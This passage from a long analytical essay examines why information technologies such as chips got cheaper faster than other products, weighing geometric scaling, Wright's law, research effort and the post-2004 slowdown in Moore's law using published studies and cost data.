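The two groups don't overlap. Even laser diodes, the slowest of the five, improved three times as fast as polyester fibre. Some individual figures are uncertain. DNA sequencing, for example, had a volatility of 0.83 over 13 years, so the margin on its drift is about 0.46 either way (two standard errors). But no plausible error in one row would close the gap between the groups.

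The comparison group is a bigger problem. Of the 48 other technologies, 39 are chemicals or metals, and Farmer and Lafond took much of the chemical data from a single book that the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972. The table therefore mostly compares electronics with mid-20th-century plastics and industrial chemicals, and it leaves out medical devices, tools and most machinery.

Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, tried to use patents to cover every technology. They sorted about five million US patents, granted between 1976 and 2015, into 1,757 technologies. Nobody has measured performance over time for most of these, so they estimated each technology's rate of improvement from patent citations. A patent is central if it often lies on the chains of citations that connect other patents. Among 30 technologies with measured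 performance, those with more central patents had improved faster, with a correlation of about 0.8 between average centrality and the logarithm of the improvement rate. Singh and his co-authors then applied this relationship to the other technologies. Centrality is measured on a scale from 0 to 1, and an increase of 0.1 in a technology's average nearly doubles its estimated rate.

The average technology improves by 19% a year on these estimates, but more than 60% of technologies improve by less than 12.5%. Candles improve by 2.8% and hammocks by 3.4%. Only 201 technologies exceed 36.5%, the rate the researchers use for chips. They include 106 of the 174 technologies in the computing and communications category, or 61%, compared with roughly 6% of technologies in other categories. The 20 fastest are all related to software. One of them, software for engine control, improves by an estimated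 176% a year, while internal combustion engines improve by 14%.

This broader survey supports the modest version, but its highest figures deserve little trust. The top estimate is 229% a year for client-server network management, which would multiply performance by almost 150,000 in a decade, and it isn't clear what would have improved that much. Measured rates in largely the same set of reference technologies run only from about 3% to 65%, so the software estimates extend the relationship far beyond the data behind it. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have rarely measured software performance over long periods. The method also gives magnetic storage a rate of 19.5%, about the average for all technologies, whereas in Farmer and Lafond's data the cost of hard disks fell with a drift of −0.58. The patent category covers more than hard disks, but the two rates still differ threefold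 for one of the main examples.

### Why smaller is better

The proposed cause of the gap is that a bit has no required size. A bit is a choice between two states, and any physical difference that a device can reliably detect can represent it. A smaller mark on a disk stores the same bit as a larger one, whereas a tonne of steel must still weigh a tonne. Shrinking the mark saves material, and shrinking a transistor also saves energy and time.

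Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM worked out rules for shrinking transistors in 1974. They reduced every dimension and the voltage by the same factor, which keeps the electric field inside the transistor unchanged. Halving the dimensions, for example, means halving the voltage too.

Each transistor then takes up a quarter of the area, so four fit where one did before. Its capacitance, the charge it holds per volt, is proportional to its area divided by the thickness of the insulating layer. That thickness has halved, so the capacitance halves. The voltage has also halved, so the transistor needs only a quarter of the charge to switch. The current that delivers this charge halves, so the switching time, which is the charge divided by the current, halves too. The energy used in each switch is proportional to the capacitance times the square of the voltage, so it falls to ½ × ¼, or an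 eighth.

The new transistor switches twice as often and uses an eighth of the energy each time, so it consumes a quarter of the power. Four of them fit in the area of the old one and together consume the same power, so the chip gets no hotter. The same area performs eight times as many switching operations per second. If a square centimetre of silicon still costs the same, the cost per transistor falls to a quarter and the cost per operation to an eighth. Engineers could repeat the step as long as they could keep lowering the voltage, which later became impossible.

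Farmer and Lafond cite Jeffrey Funk's 2013 explanation of Moore's law, which rests on the general idea of geometric scaling. When the size of an object changes, its length, area and volume change by different factors, so the costs and benefits that depend on them also change at different rates. Many older technologies benefit from being built larger. Basnet and Magee (2016), in *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, use the example of a blast furnace. Its capacity depends on its volume, which is proportional to the cube of its size, while its cost depends mainly on its surface area, which is proportional to the square. Capacity per dollar is therefore proportional to size. In an earlier study of real furnaces, doubling the capacity raised the cost by about 60%, which is close to what this scaling predicts.

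For chips, Basnet and Magee find that computations per second in a given volume are proportional to 1/size³, in line with the factor of eight above. By scaling alone, engineers can improve a chip a thousandfold if they make its features ten times smaller, but they would have to make a blast furnace a thousand times taller for the same gain. Some technologies reach their limits even sooner. A larger engine produces more power per litre because it loses proportionally less heat through its surface, but power per litre approaches a fixed ceiling as the engine grows.

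Two rows of the table help test whether size is what matters. Most solar panels use silicon, as chips do, but a panel needs a large surface to catch sunlight, and its cost fell by 10% a year, not 39%. Televisions handle information, but viewers need a screen they can see from across the room, and the cost of a television fell by only 7% a year. So rapid cost decline seems to be a property of products that can shrink, and many information technologies happen to be among them.

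But Dennard's rules don't determine whether the industry takes four years or forty to halve a transistor's dimensions. They give the gain from doing so, which explains why shrinking was worthwhile, but something else has to explain the pace. Shrinking on a two-year cycle also accounts for a drift of only −0.35, short of the measured −0.50, so manufacturers must have found other savings too.

### A model of the differences

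Basnet and Magee also offer an explanation for the speed. They treat inventions as combinations of existing ideas. In their simulation, ideas pair up at each step, and each pair has a fixed probability of producing a new idea. If that probability is 25%, the stock of ideas grows by an average of 12.5% per step, because each attempt requires two ideas. The growth is exponential because every new idea can be combined with others later.

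If inventors can use each basic idea only once in any combination, the growth eventually stops. Ten basic ideas allow 1,023 combinations, and twenty allow more than a million. In the model, science prevents stagnation by supplying new basic ideas, and technology helps science advance by providing better instruments.

Each technology draws on the same stock of ideas but benefits from it to a different degree. The model's main equation is

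improvement rate = K × A / d

where K is the growth rate of the stock of ideas, A measures how strongly performance depends on size, and d is the number of components that a change in one component affects, counting itself. A chip has an A of 3 or more, while a furnace or engine has about 1 at most. A high d slows progress because an improvement to one part often spoils another, and designers have to reject it. If K is 0.1, a technology with an A of 3 and a d of 2 improves at a rate of 0.15 a year. With an A of 1 and a d of 6, the rate is below 0.02.

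Information technology may have a second advantage in the interaction term. Basnet and Magee draw on the engineer Daniel Whitney, who argued that machines that carry power are harder to divide into independent parts than chips that carry information. For example, the parts that send and receive power have to match to transfer it efficiently, so a change in one forces a change in the other. Ease of division could also explain rapid progress in software, which has no physical parts to shrink but which programmers deliberately divide into modules.

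The evidence for the model is thin so far. Chips improve about seven times as fast as combustion engines. Scaling would account for a factor of three or four, leaving a factor of about two for interactions. But Basnet and Magee accept that comparing two technologies is not a rigorous test, and think at least ten are needed. They also assume that a 1% increase in successful ideas changes the relevant dimension by 1%, which nobody has measured. There is better support for the model's prediction that random variation in the supply of ideas should produce larger fluctuations in technologies that improve faster. Farmer and Lafond found that volatility rises with the rate of improvement.

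The model also assumes that every idea takes part in an attempted combination at every step, so the number of attempts grows with the stock of ideas. If inventors made the same number of attempts each year, the stock would grow linearly rather than exponentially. Basnet and Magee defend the assumption by citing exponential growth in patents, research spending and the number of engineers. In their account, the nature of a technology determines how much it gains from the world's inventive effort, but that effort has to keep growing for any technology to improve exponentially. Singh and colleagues find that the number of patents in a technology explains only about 2% of the variation in estimated rates of improvement. This fits the model, in which technologies draw on ideas from other fields, but it doesn't show what would happen if total effort stopped growing.

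### How much the comparison can bear

The five fast technologies in the table are related, so they don't count as five independent cases. Hard disks contain chips and share a market with them, manufacturers use related methods to make laser diodes and transistors, and sequencing depends on cheap computers to analyse its data. If progress in chips drove progress in the others, the table mostly shows one success and its effects. The patent estimates have the same problem, because they measure how closely a technology is connected with others, and almost everything now has some connection with computing.

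The data also overrepresent successful products, because Farmer and Lafond chose series mainly by availability and people rarely keep decades of prices for a product that failed. Intel's charge-coupled memories handled information and had no required size, but nobody plots their prices. Farmer and Lafond also dropped 13 series because their costs hadn't fallen significantly. This can't have created the gap, since none of the 13 was computer hardware and removing them made the slower group look better. One was nuclear electricity, whose cost rose by about 14% a year.

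Researchers can also try different measures until they find one with a trend. In *Moore's law, Wright's law and the Countdown to Exponential Space*, Berleant, Kodali and colleagues (2021) asked whether space exploration improves exponentially. The launch mass of spacecraft changed little or not at all over time, so they settled on how long a spacecraft keeps working, which doubled about every seven years. This measure is sensible, but they chose it because it showed a useful trend. For NASA's missions since the early 1990s, the doubling time was 17 years. Long regular trends aren't unique to information technology either. *Discovering a Regularity* (2019) claims to have found one in small arms that spans 800 years.

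The choice of unit can also distort measured cost declines. An instruction on one processor can do more work than an instruction on another, so a million instructions per second doesn't always represent the same amount of work. If a new word processor needs ten times as many computations as the old one to do the same job, the cost of computing falls faster than the cost of word processing. Outside computing, unit prices often understate the decline, because a price per television or per car ignores improvements in the product. Farmer and Lafond mention televisions as a bad case for this reason.

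Better measurement would probably narrow the gap but is unlikely to close it. To match even laser diodes, black-and-white televisions would have had to improve in quality by about a third every year, making a set more than 400 times as good at the end of the 22-year series as at the start.

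## The case that production and research effort drive costs down

The cost of transistors looks much less exceptional when plotted against the total number ever made than against time. Lafond and colleagues collected cost and production figures for 51 products. In their data, the cost of a transistor fell 44% with each doubling of cumulative production, and the cost of formaldehyde fell 42%. Transistors got cheaper about seven times as fast as formaldehyde from year to year, but their cumulative production doubled every fourteen months, while formaldehyde's took eight years to double. Perhaps chips improved quickly because the world made so many of them and spent so much on improving them.

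### Wright's law and Sahal's identity

In logarithms, Wright's law is a straight line:

log c = a + ω · log Z

Here c is the cost of one unit, Z is cumulative production, a is a constant and ω (omega) is the experience exponent, which is negative when cost falls as production accumulates. Each doubling of Z multiplies the cost by 2^ω, so a 20% fall per doubling corresponds to an ω of about −0.32.

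The generalized Moore's law has the same form, with time in place of log Z. Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979 that the two can describe the same data. Suppose cumulative production grows at a steady logarithmic rate r, so that log Z = log Z₀ + r·t. Substituting this into Wright's law gives

log c = (a + ω · log Z₀) + ω · r · t

The part in brackets is constant, so cost falls exponentially with time, and the drift is μ = ω·r. Conversely, any product whose cost falls exponentially while its cumulative production grows exponentially will appear to obey Wright's law with ω = μ/r, whatever caused the two trends.

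Suppose r = 0.70 and μ = −0.50, which are made-up figures close to those for transistors. Then ω is −0.50/0.70, or −0.71, which means cost falls 39% per doubling of cumulative production. At this growth rate cumulative production doubles in almost exactly a year, so cost also falls 39% a year, and both laws fit equally well. If production growth then halves to 0.35, Wright's law predicts a drift of −0.71 × 0.35 = −0.25, or a fall of 22% a year, while the time trend still predicts 39%. After ten years, cost would be about 1/150 of its starting value under the time trend and 1/12 under Wright's law.

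The gap would widen slowly, because a sudden slowdown in yearly output lowers the growth rate of cumulative production only gradually. In this example, that rate would still be about 0.47 two years after the slowdown and 0.38 after five.

Sahal's identity holds well for most of the products that Lafond and colleagues studied. The table shows six of them. A few drifts differ from those given earlier because the data cover different years.

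| Technology | Growth of cumulative production (r) | ω | Fall in cost per doubling | ω × r | Measured drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 0.58 | −0.85 | 44% | −0.49 | −0.50 |
| DRAM memory | 0.63 | −0.68 | 38% | −0.43 | −0.45 |
| Laser diodes | 0.82 | −0.27 | 17% | −0.22 | −0.29 |
| Solar panels | 0.32 | −0.38 | 23% | −0.12 | −0.12 |
| Formaldehyde | 0.085 | −0.79 | 42% | −0.07 | −0.07 |
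| Milk | 0.007 | −2.59 | 83% | −0.02 | −0.02 |

Information technologies improve faster than others in good part because their production grows faster. Transistors improved about four times as fast as polyester fibre, the fastest of the unrelated products in the earlier comparison. Their cumulative production grew 2.2 times as fast and their ω was 1.8 times as large, so each factor contributed about half of the lead. Laser diodes improved less per doubling of cumulative production than solar panels did, and got cheaper faster only because their production grew so quickly.

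The milk figure is a reason to be cautious about the others. It implies that doubling the total amount of milk ever produced would cut its cost by 83%, which nobody would expect. At the growth rate in the table, that doubling would take about a century. The exponent is large because it divides a slow fall in cost by even slower growth in production. The close match between transistors and formaldehyde could also be a coincidence, since steady trends alone can't show that production lowered the cost of either.

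### Forecasting contests between the two laws

If one law is closer to the truth, it should forecast better. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested six formulas on 62 technologies, each with 10 to 39 years of data. They used hindcasts, which are forecasts made only from earlier data and then compared with what happened. Moore's law relates cost to time. Wright's law relates it to cumulative production, and they tested it both with and without a one-year lag. A fourth formula used only annual production, as we would expect if costs fell purely through economies of scale. The other two combined cumulative production with either annual production or time.

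Wright's law, which predicts costs from cumulative production, gave the most accurate forecasts, but its lead over Moore's law at long horizons was only borderline statistically significant. Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws. At short horizons, forecasts based on annual production were less accurate than those based on cumulative production, which suggests that firms learn from experience as well as gaining from scale.

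The formula that combined cumulative production with time fit past data well but forecast so badly that the researchers dropped it. When two causes rise almost exactly together, the data can't show how much each contributed, and a little noise can make the formula attribute nearly all of the effect to either one. The split doesn't affect forecasts while both keep rising as before, but it affects them greatly once the two stop rising together.

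Lafond and colleagues used a different method on a largely overlapping set of 51 products and also found Wright's law only slightly ahead, even though their test favored it by using the actual production of later years. A real forecaster would have to predict that production too, so if it is likely to keep growing as before, Moore's law is simpler to use and almost as accurate. They note that an earlier study by Stephan Alberth found Wright's law vastly better, but Alberth forecast costs a set number of doublings of cumulative production ahead, rather than a set number of years.

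The laws perform so similarly partly because adding up production smooths out its fluctuations. For formaldehyde, the standard deviation of yearly growth was 0.078 for production but only 0.005 for cumulative production. Nagy and his co-authors say their database has too few products whose output grew unevenly enough to tell the laws apart.

Solar power should eventually provide a test of whether costs fall with time or with production. In *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026) calculate that if solar and wind kept growing at current rates, they would supply all the world's useful energy by about 2036, so growth has to slow before then. A time trend puts the cost of solar electricity at about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050, while Wright's law, with plausible slower growth, puts it at $12 to $15. That difference is small compared with the uncertainty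 in the forecasts, so even costs in 2050 may not settle the question.

### When falling costs cause the production

Production may also rise because costs fall, since cheaper goods sell better. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, use a model by William Nordhaus to show how this can mislead us. In the model, cost falls at a rate h that doesn't depend on production, plus b times the growth of cumulative production. Production grows at a rate d for outside reasons, such as rising incomes, and by a further ε% for each 1% fall in price. If price equals cost and both trends are steady, the measured exponent is

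ω = −(h + b·d) / (h·ε + d)

If b is zero, production has no effect on cost. With h at 0.50, ε at 1 and d at 0.20, cost falls with a drift of −0.50, production grows at 0.50 + 0.20 = 0.70, and the measured ω is −0.71. These are the same figures as in the earlier illustration, where doubling production seemed to cut the cost by 39%. But here a government that paid for extra output would not reduce the cost.

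### Production in the Second World War

Wartime orders largely avoid this problem, since governments didn't order more tanks and bombers just because they had become cheaper. The United States increased its defence spending almost thirtyfold between 1940 and 1942. In 1940, price was one of twelve criteria for awarding contracts. By March 1942 the War Production Board had cut the list to three, dropping price. Officials looked for fast delivery, saved the best facilities for the most difficult items and preferred firms that needed the least new machinery. Orders later levelled off and fell, so production didn't follow a smooth exponential, which makes its effect on costs easier to separate from that of time.

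Production of Ford's M-20 armoured car began in May 1943, peaked at 400 a month that September, fell sharply by the next spring and never returned to its peak. But the labour needed per car fell more or less continuously. This counts against the idea that costs depend on the current scale of output, but it is consistent with costs falling either with accumulated experience or simply with time.

Lafond and colleagues therefore pooled data on many products. They related the monthly change in log cost to the change in log cumulative production, plus a constant. The constant captures any decline in cost that would have happened regardless of how much each firm produced. They used three datasets, two of which they built partly from archives.

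| Data | What they cover | Experience exponent | Share of decline due to the time trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours per unit | 152 series for aircraft, ships and vehicles | −0.22 | 33% |
| Unit cost | 523 military products of all kinds | −0.06 | 60% |
| Contract prices | 7 branches of the War Department | −0.11 | 54% |

In the first set, labour hours per unit fell by about 6.6% a month, of which experience accounted for 4.4 points and the time trend for 2.2. Most of those series come from aircraft plants, which improved unusually fast. Firms also installed a lot of machinery during the war, which reduces labour hours more than it does total cost. The unit-cost data are probably a better guide, although they have only two observations per product. The journal version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), concludes that experience and outside progress mattered "in roughly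 similar proportions."

Some of the estimates are fragile. Nobody knows exactly how much of each product firms had made before the war, and other plausible assumptions raise the time trend's share to as much as 70%. In the contract prices, the effect of experience disappears if each branch has its own time trend, though the margin of error is wide. The main estimate for these prices also leaves out the branch that bought common goods such as clothing, because its prices rose. Wartime factories mostly mass-produced fixed designs, whereas chipmakers replace their designs every few years.

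The time trend also includes anything that made production cheaper regardless of a product's own output, such as research in other industries. It therefore doesn't measure how technology improves "by nature", and effort in a broad sense could account for more than half. Experience also isn't necessarily learning on the factory floor. Later research on the wartime Liberty ships found that much of the apparent learning came from better equipment. At Boeing's B-17 plant in Seattle, productivity stopped growing when production slowed, even though cumulative production was still rising. Large orders may lower costs mainly by making investment worthwhile.

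### Improvement before the first sale

Research can lower costs before a product reaches the market. *Rapid improvements with no commercial production* (Funk and Magee, 2015) examined 13 technologies that became significantly cheaper or better while nobody was producing them commercially. Wright's law can't explain this if experience comes only from commercial production. The improvements came from research in which scientists created new materials, changed processes and made features smaller. Funk later wrote in *What Does Innovation Today Tell Us About the US Economy Tomorrow?* (Issues in Science and Technology) that new materials enabled most of these improvements. Because the study chose technologies that had improved, it shows that research can succeed without commercial production, but it doesn't show how often such research fails.

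Coal power shows that production can continue for decades without lowering costs. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (McNerney, Farmer and Trancik, 2010) covers the United States from 1882 to 2006. The earliest plants turned less than 3% of the energy in coal into electricity. Average efficiency rose above 30% by about 1960 and stayed at 32 to 34% for the next fifty years. Further gains would have required higher temperatures and pressures, and the fuel savings did not justify the more expensive plants. Construction costs fell until 1970 and then rose until 1990, at least partly because of pollution controls. Wright's law with a fixed negative exponent rules out such a rise because cumulative production never falls. Moore's law with a fixed negative drift rules it out too.

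The price of coal had no long-term trend. However cheap the plant becomes, its electricity can't cost less than the fuel it burns. More generally, effort can't lower a total cost below the cost of the parts it can't improve.

### Researchers and factories

The best-known measure of research effort on chips comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. They added up the research spending of chip firms and equipment makers and divided it by the wages of skilled workers to get the number of researchers the money could have paid for. This number was about 18 times as high in 2014 as in 1971. The number of transistors on a chip grew by about 35% a year throughout, so progress per researcher fell by a factor of 18, or about 6.8% a year.

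Their explanation is that each doubling is harder than the last. A simple version of this is

growth of density = k · N / D^φ

where N is research effort, D is the density already reached, k is a constant and φ says how quickly progress gets harder. Growth stays at 0.35 a year only if N rises as fast as D^φ. With N growing at 0.068, φ must be 0.068/0.35, or about 0.19. If the industry had kept its research at the 1971 level, density would have doubled about ten times by 2014 instead of about 22 times, and by the end it would have been growing at only 9% a year. The steady pace of Moore's law would then be the result of growing effort cancelling out growing difficulty.

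One objection to this measure is that it treats a constant percentage gain as a constant amount of progress, although the latest doubling adds far more transistors to a chip than the first did. Thomas Philippon argues in *Additive Growth* (2022) that productivity in whole economies rises by roughly equal absolute amounts, which would mean we should expect percentage growth per researcher to fall. This objection is weaker for chips, because their transistor counts did double at a steady rate. A more serious problem is that firms also did research to make chips faster, more energy-efficient and easier to design, and the measure counts none of those gains as output. Rivals also duplicated one another's work when they each developed the same process. Some of the eighteenfold increase in research effort therefore went to duplicated work or to improvements other than density.

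Here too, causation may run in reverse, from progress to research effort. Sales revenue is price times quantity, so if prices follow costs, revenue grows at roughly r + μ. For transistors that is 0.58 − 0.50, or about 8% a year, slightly more than the growth in research effort. If firms had always spent the same share of revenue on research, that alone would have produced most of the increase in effort. The extra research may have sustained the pace of progress, but revenue from that progress also paid for the research. We can't determine from Bloom and his co-authors' totals how much slower progress would have been without the extra research.

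Chip factories depend on sales in the same way. Under a rule of thumb named after Arthur Rock, the investor who raised Intel's first money, the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. Intel started in 1968 with $2.5 million. In December 2022 the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC put the cost of its first two factories in Arizona at about $40 billion.

A more expensive factory can still make cheaper transistors if it makes enough of them. At a drift of −0.50, the cost of a transistor falls to about a seventh in four years. If a new factory costs twice as much as one built four years earlier and accounts for the same share of total cost, it has to make about fifteen times as many transistors over its life. Total production in the transistor data grew about tenfold every four years, so the industry would have needed roughly a third fewer factories after each four-year period. This arithmetic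 is crude, but it fits the shrinking number of companies that develop the most advanced processes. It also means that the old rate of cost decline depended on customers finding uses for far more transistors.

### Expected sales and the role of belief

A company deciding whether to pay for research considers its future sales rather than its past ones. Suppose a project costs $1 million and would save $1 on each unit. It pays off only if the company expects to make over a million more units. A product with high past output usually has high expected output as well, so past production can predict falling costs even if nobody learned anything from it.

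Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen (2000), in *What's Experience Got to Do With It?*, studied 221 specialty chemicals made by a large American company, using detailed cost and research records and interviews with people who worked there. Costs fell most closely in line with cumulative production for the chemicals whose costs the company had specifically tried to cut, particularly through research on the production process. Experience in making a chemical generally neither prompted this research nor informed it. But the company expected to sell more of the chemicals it had already made in large quantities, and this influenced which projects it chose.

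One company's chemicals may not be typical, and managers and workers in the wartime plants may well have learned by doing. But if chips followed the same pattern as the chemicals, belief and effort would be successive steps in one process instead of rival explanations. A chipmaker that trusts Moore's law expects large new markets for cheaper transistors, so it pays for the research and the factory that make them cheaper. Firms don't need to coordinate in the way described earlier for this to happen, since even a monopolist would invest more if it expected to sell more.

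Firms that believe in Moore's law could still be wrong about the return on their investment. If each doubling needs more research and a more expensive factory, firms will eventually expect the next generation of chips to work but not to be profitable. The effort explanation predicts that costs will then fall more slowly, even if the industry remains confident that transistors can keep shrinking.

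## Where the chip curve bent while the belief persisted

Chips fell behind their old pace while leading firms still insisted that Moore's law was alive. Intel told investors in September 2017 that the law still held, three years after launching its latest generation of chips. In 2022 ASML said the industry was still doubling components every two years. Intel's chief executive, Pat Gelsinger, also defended the law that year, although Jensen Huang of the chip designer Nvidia declared it dead. If belief alone had set the pace, the companies that still believed in the law should have maintained it.

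Intel's schedule is better evidence of what its managers believed than their public statements, because a firm risks little by sounding optimistic. *Measuring Moore's Law* (Flamm, 2021) describes Intel's plan to introduce a new manufacturing process every two years and a new processor design in the year between. Intel named this cycle "tick-tock" in 2007 and did not officially abandon it until its 2016 annual report.

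### Speed and energy efficiency

Speed stalled first. Under Dennard's rules, engineers lowered the voltage each time they shrank a transistor, which kept the chip from getting hotter. By the mid-2000s, leakage was preventing further voltage cuts. A transistor switches on when its control voltage passes a threshold, but a little current leaks through even below the threshold. To lower the voltage without slowing the transistor down, engineers have to lower the threshold too, and the leakage then grows exponentially. Even in an ideal transistor at room temperature, lowering the threshold by 60 millivolts multiplies the leakage by ten, and lowering it by 200 millivolts multiplies it by about 2,000.

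If engineers halve every dimension of a transistor but leave the voltage alone, each switch takes half as much energy, compared with an eighth if they halve the voltage too. Four transistors fit where one did before, so the chip gives off twice as much heat per square centimetre at the old speed and four times as much if the speed doubles.

Clock speeds levelled off around 2004. Intel's fastest chips stayed at or below 4 gigahertz for years, and IBM's mainframe processors, which had special cooling, reached 5.5 gigahertz in 2012 and then fell back. Intel used its extra transistors to put several processors, called cores, on one chip. Extra cores speed up a program only if its work can be divided among them. If a tenth of the work has to run in sequence, four cores make the program about 3 times as fast and sixteen make it 6.4 times as fast, but no number of cores can make it more than ten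 times as fast. Heat also limits how many cores can run at once. Researchers projected that by 2018 as many as half of a chip's cores might have to stay switched off.

On one standard set of tests, Flamm finds that Intel's desktop processors improved by 58% a year from 1995 to 2000, 33% a year from 2000 to 2004 and 17% a year from 2005 to 2016.

Gains in energy efficiency slowed around the same time. Jonathan Koomey, who studies the energy use of computers, reported in 2010 that computations per joule had doubled about every 1.57 years since the 1950s. When he and Samuel Naffziger re-examined the data in 2016, they found that the doubling time after 2000 was about 2.6 years. At that slower rate, efficiency increases about 14-fold in a decade, compared with about 83-fold at the earlier rate.

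Neither slowdown followed a loss of confidence in Moore's law. In 2001 the industry's roadmaps still showed it continuing for several generations. Intel gave up on faster clocks because its chips were overheating, but transistors kept shrinking on schedule, so their cost could keep falling.

### Intel's late generation

Intel kept introducing new chip generations on time for another decade. *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2017) reports an average of 1.9 years between generations, both from 1994 to 2004 and from 2004 to 2014. The 14-nanometre generation came out in 2014 (such names no longer describe a dimension on the chip). Intel expected the 10-nanometre generation about three years later, but in 2018 it postponed volume production until late 2019, more than five years after the 14-nanometre generation.

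A delay like this slows the fall in cost even if the new process works as well as planned. Intel had projected that a transistor would cost 41% less in the new generation. Over the planned three and a quarter years, that is a fall of about 15% a year. (Flamm gives 21%, which matches a gap of two and a quarter years.) With the delay, the same reduction works out to 9.7% a year.

Part of the slowdown was specific to Intel. In early 2017 TSMC was reportedly making chips in volume for Apple on a process it called 10-nanometre, though many in the industry thought this was only half a generation ahead of Intel's 14-nanometre process. In 2019 TSMC and Samsung both said they were keeping pace with Moore's law, so we can't treat Intel's five-year gap as the pace of the whole industry.

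### What happened to the cost of a transistor

In 2015 Intel showed its shareholders how its manufacturing costs had changed since 2002. It left out the dollar amounts and gave each figure relative to its value for the 130-nanometre generation, which it set to 1. Flamm read the values off Intel's chart.

| Generation | Year | Cost of processing a square millimetre of silicon | Area per transistor | Cost per transistor |
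|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 nm | 2002 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 90 nm | 2004 | 1.09 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| 65 nm | 2006 | 1.24 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| 45 nm | 2008 | 1.43 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| 32 nm | 2010 | 1.64 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| 22 nm | 2012 | 1.93 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| 14 nm | 2014 | 2.49 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

Even by Intel's account, the cost of a transistor fell by only about 17% a year, a drift of −0.18, about half the −0.35 expected from a two-year cycle. The area per transistor shrank by only 38% in most generations, not by half, because the wiring between transistors took up more room. Processing costs also rose. Larger wafers had brought those costs back down in the past, but the move from 300-millimetre to 450-millimetre wafers, which the industry expected at the 22-nanometre generation, still hadn't happened by 2020.

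Intel had given its investors a different history in 2012, in which the cost per transistor fell by about 30% a year in the early 2000s but by only 18% a year after the 45-nanometre generation. The 2015 version lowered the earlier rates to between 12% and 18%, so the slowdown disappeared. Flamm thinks one likely reason is that Intel stopped counting the transistors on its actual chips and began to use a theoretical density that ignored some of the space lost to wiring. The two versions differ much less for 2008 to 2012, with declines of between 13% and 18% a year.

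Companies that design chips but pay others to make them fared worse. From about 2012, Nvidia, AMD, Qualcomm and Broadcom complained that their cost per transistor was falling more slowly or had stopped falling. Published charts showed this cost rising after the 28-nanometre generation, and in 2015 a Samsung marketing director said it had risen at 14 nanometres and would keep rising. Flamm advises caution with these charts because they rarely list the assumed products and volumes.

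Volume could explain why Intel and these companies reported such different costs. Before a factory can print a chip, someone has to design it and pay for masks, the plates that carry the circuit pattern. A set of masks cost $450,000 to $700,000 for the 130-nanometre generation and an estimated $10 million to $18 million for the 14-nanometre one. In a fairly large order of 5,000 wafers, the newer masks add $2,000 to $3,600 to a wafer that costs roughly $6,000 to $10,000 to process. The older masks added about $90 to $140 to a wafer that cost $2,500 to $4,000.

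Designing an advanced chip cost about $170 million at 28 nanometres and $270 million at 14. If the newer process saves $4 on each chip, it takes 25 million chips to recover the extra $100 million. Intel sold perhaps 300 to 400 million processors in 2014, all made from a few basic designs, so each chip carried little of the design cost. The cost per transistor could therefore fall for Intel while rising for a company that sold fewer chips in the same generation. Nvidia and AMD skipped the 20-nanometre generation and kept making graphics chips at 28 nanometres for five years.

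Public figures on costs became scarce after this. Intel appears to have stopped publishing them in late 2017, and the US Bureau of Labor Statistics had already stopped publishing its processor price index in 2015. Flamm (2017), in a talk also called *Measuring Moore's Law*, said private data were getting worse too, probably because so few companies were left. We can't determine from this evidence what a transistor on a leading chip costs in 2026.

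### How fast did processor prices fall?

A slowdown could also show up in prices, but economists disagree about how to measure price changes because a new processor is rarely the same product as the one it replaces. A quality-adjusted price index is meant to separate changes in price from changes in what the buyer gets.

The official index appears to use the matched-model method, which compares each chip's price with its price a month or a year earlier and averages the changes. Suppose a chip with a performance score of 100 costs $200 and one with a score of 200 costs $400. A year later, neither price has changed, but the maker releases a new chip that scores 200 and costs $200. A matched-model index shows no change, even though buyers can now get a score of 200 for half the price.

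A hedonic index compares different models by estimating what buyers pay for quality. In its simplest form it fits

ln P = a + b · ln S + δ · D

where P is a chip's price, S is its performance score, and D is 0 in the first year and 1 in the second. The exponent b describes how steeply price rises with performance, and δ is the change in price with performance held constant. In the example b is 1. Judged by the new chip alone, δ is ln(200/400), or −0.69, which is a fall of 50%.

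Byrne and colleagues argue that the official index went wrong when Intel stopped cutting its list prices. Intel cut the price of every desktop processor it introduced in 2000 and 2001 within a year, but did so for only about 20% of those it introduced from 2010 to 2012. Intel may have been giving large customers secret discounts on older chips, or people may have bought fewer of them. Either way, the list prices of older chips would hide the decline, so Byrne and colleagues used only prices from each chip's first four quarters on sale. They measured quality with scores from SPEC, an organization that publishes standard performance tests. The table compares their preferred index with their alternatives and the official one.

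| Index | Yearly fall, 2000–04 | Yearly fall, 2004–09 | Yearly fall, 2009–13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPEC scores, new chips only | 42% | 46% | 42% |
| SPEC scores, all listed chips | 40% | 42% | 27% |
| Technical characteristics, new chips only | 41% | 18% | 14% |
| Official index | 48% | 26% | 6% |

The quality measure affects the estimate more than the choice of prices does. Based on the same early prices, the estimated quality-adjusted price decline from 2009 to 2013 is 42% a year when quality is measured by test scores, but 14% when it is measured by characteristics such as clock speed, memory and number of cores. Byrne and colleagues prefer test scores because users care about results. They also point out that quality measured by characteristics barely improved after 2010, while test scores kept rising.

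Flamm replies that fast and slow chips differ in other ways that affect what they cost to make. A model that includes only the test score may attribute the whole difference in price to performance. It then overestimates b, and as scores rise each year it also overestimates the fall in price. In a simulation he built to show the problem, the true fall in price was $10, but a model that included only speed estimated $75. His own index for Intel's desktop processors uses many characteristics and falls by only 3.5% a year from late 2010 to mid-2014.

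He also checked whether list prices still reflected what people paid. For 163 models sold online between 2000 and 2010, he found that the relationship between retail prices and Intel's list prices did not change after 2006. But Byrne and colleagues note that large computer makers could still have been getting discounts that didn't show up in retail prices.

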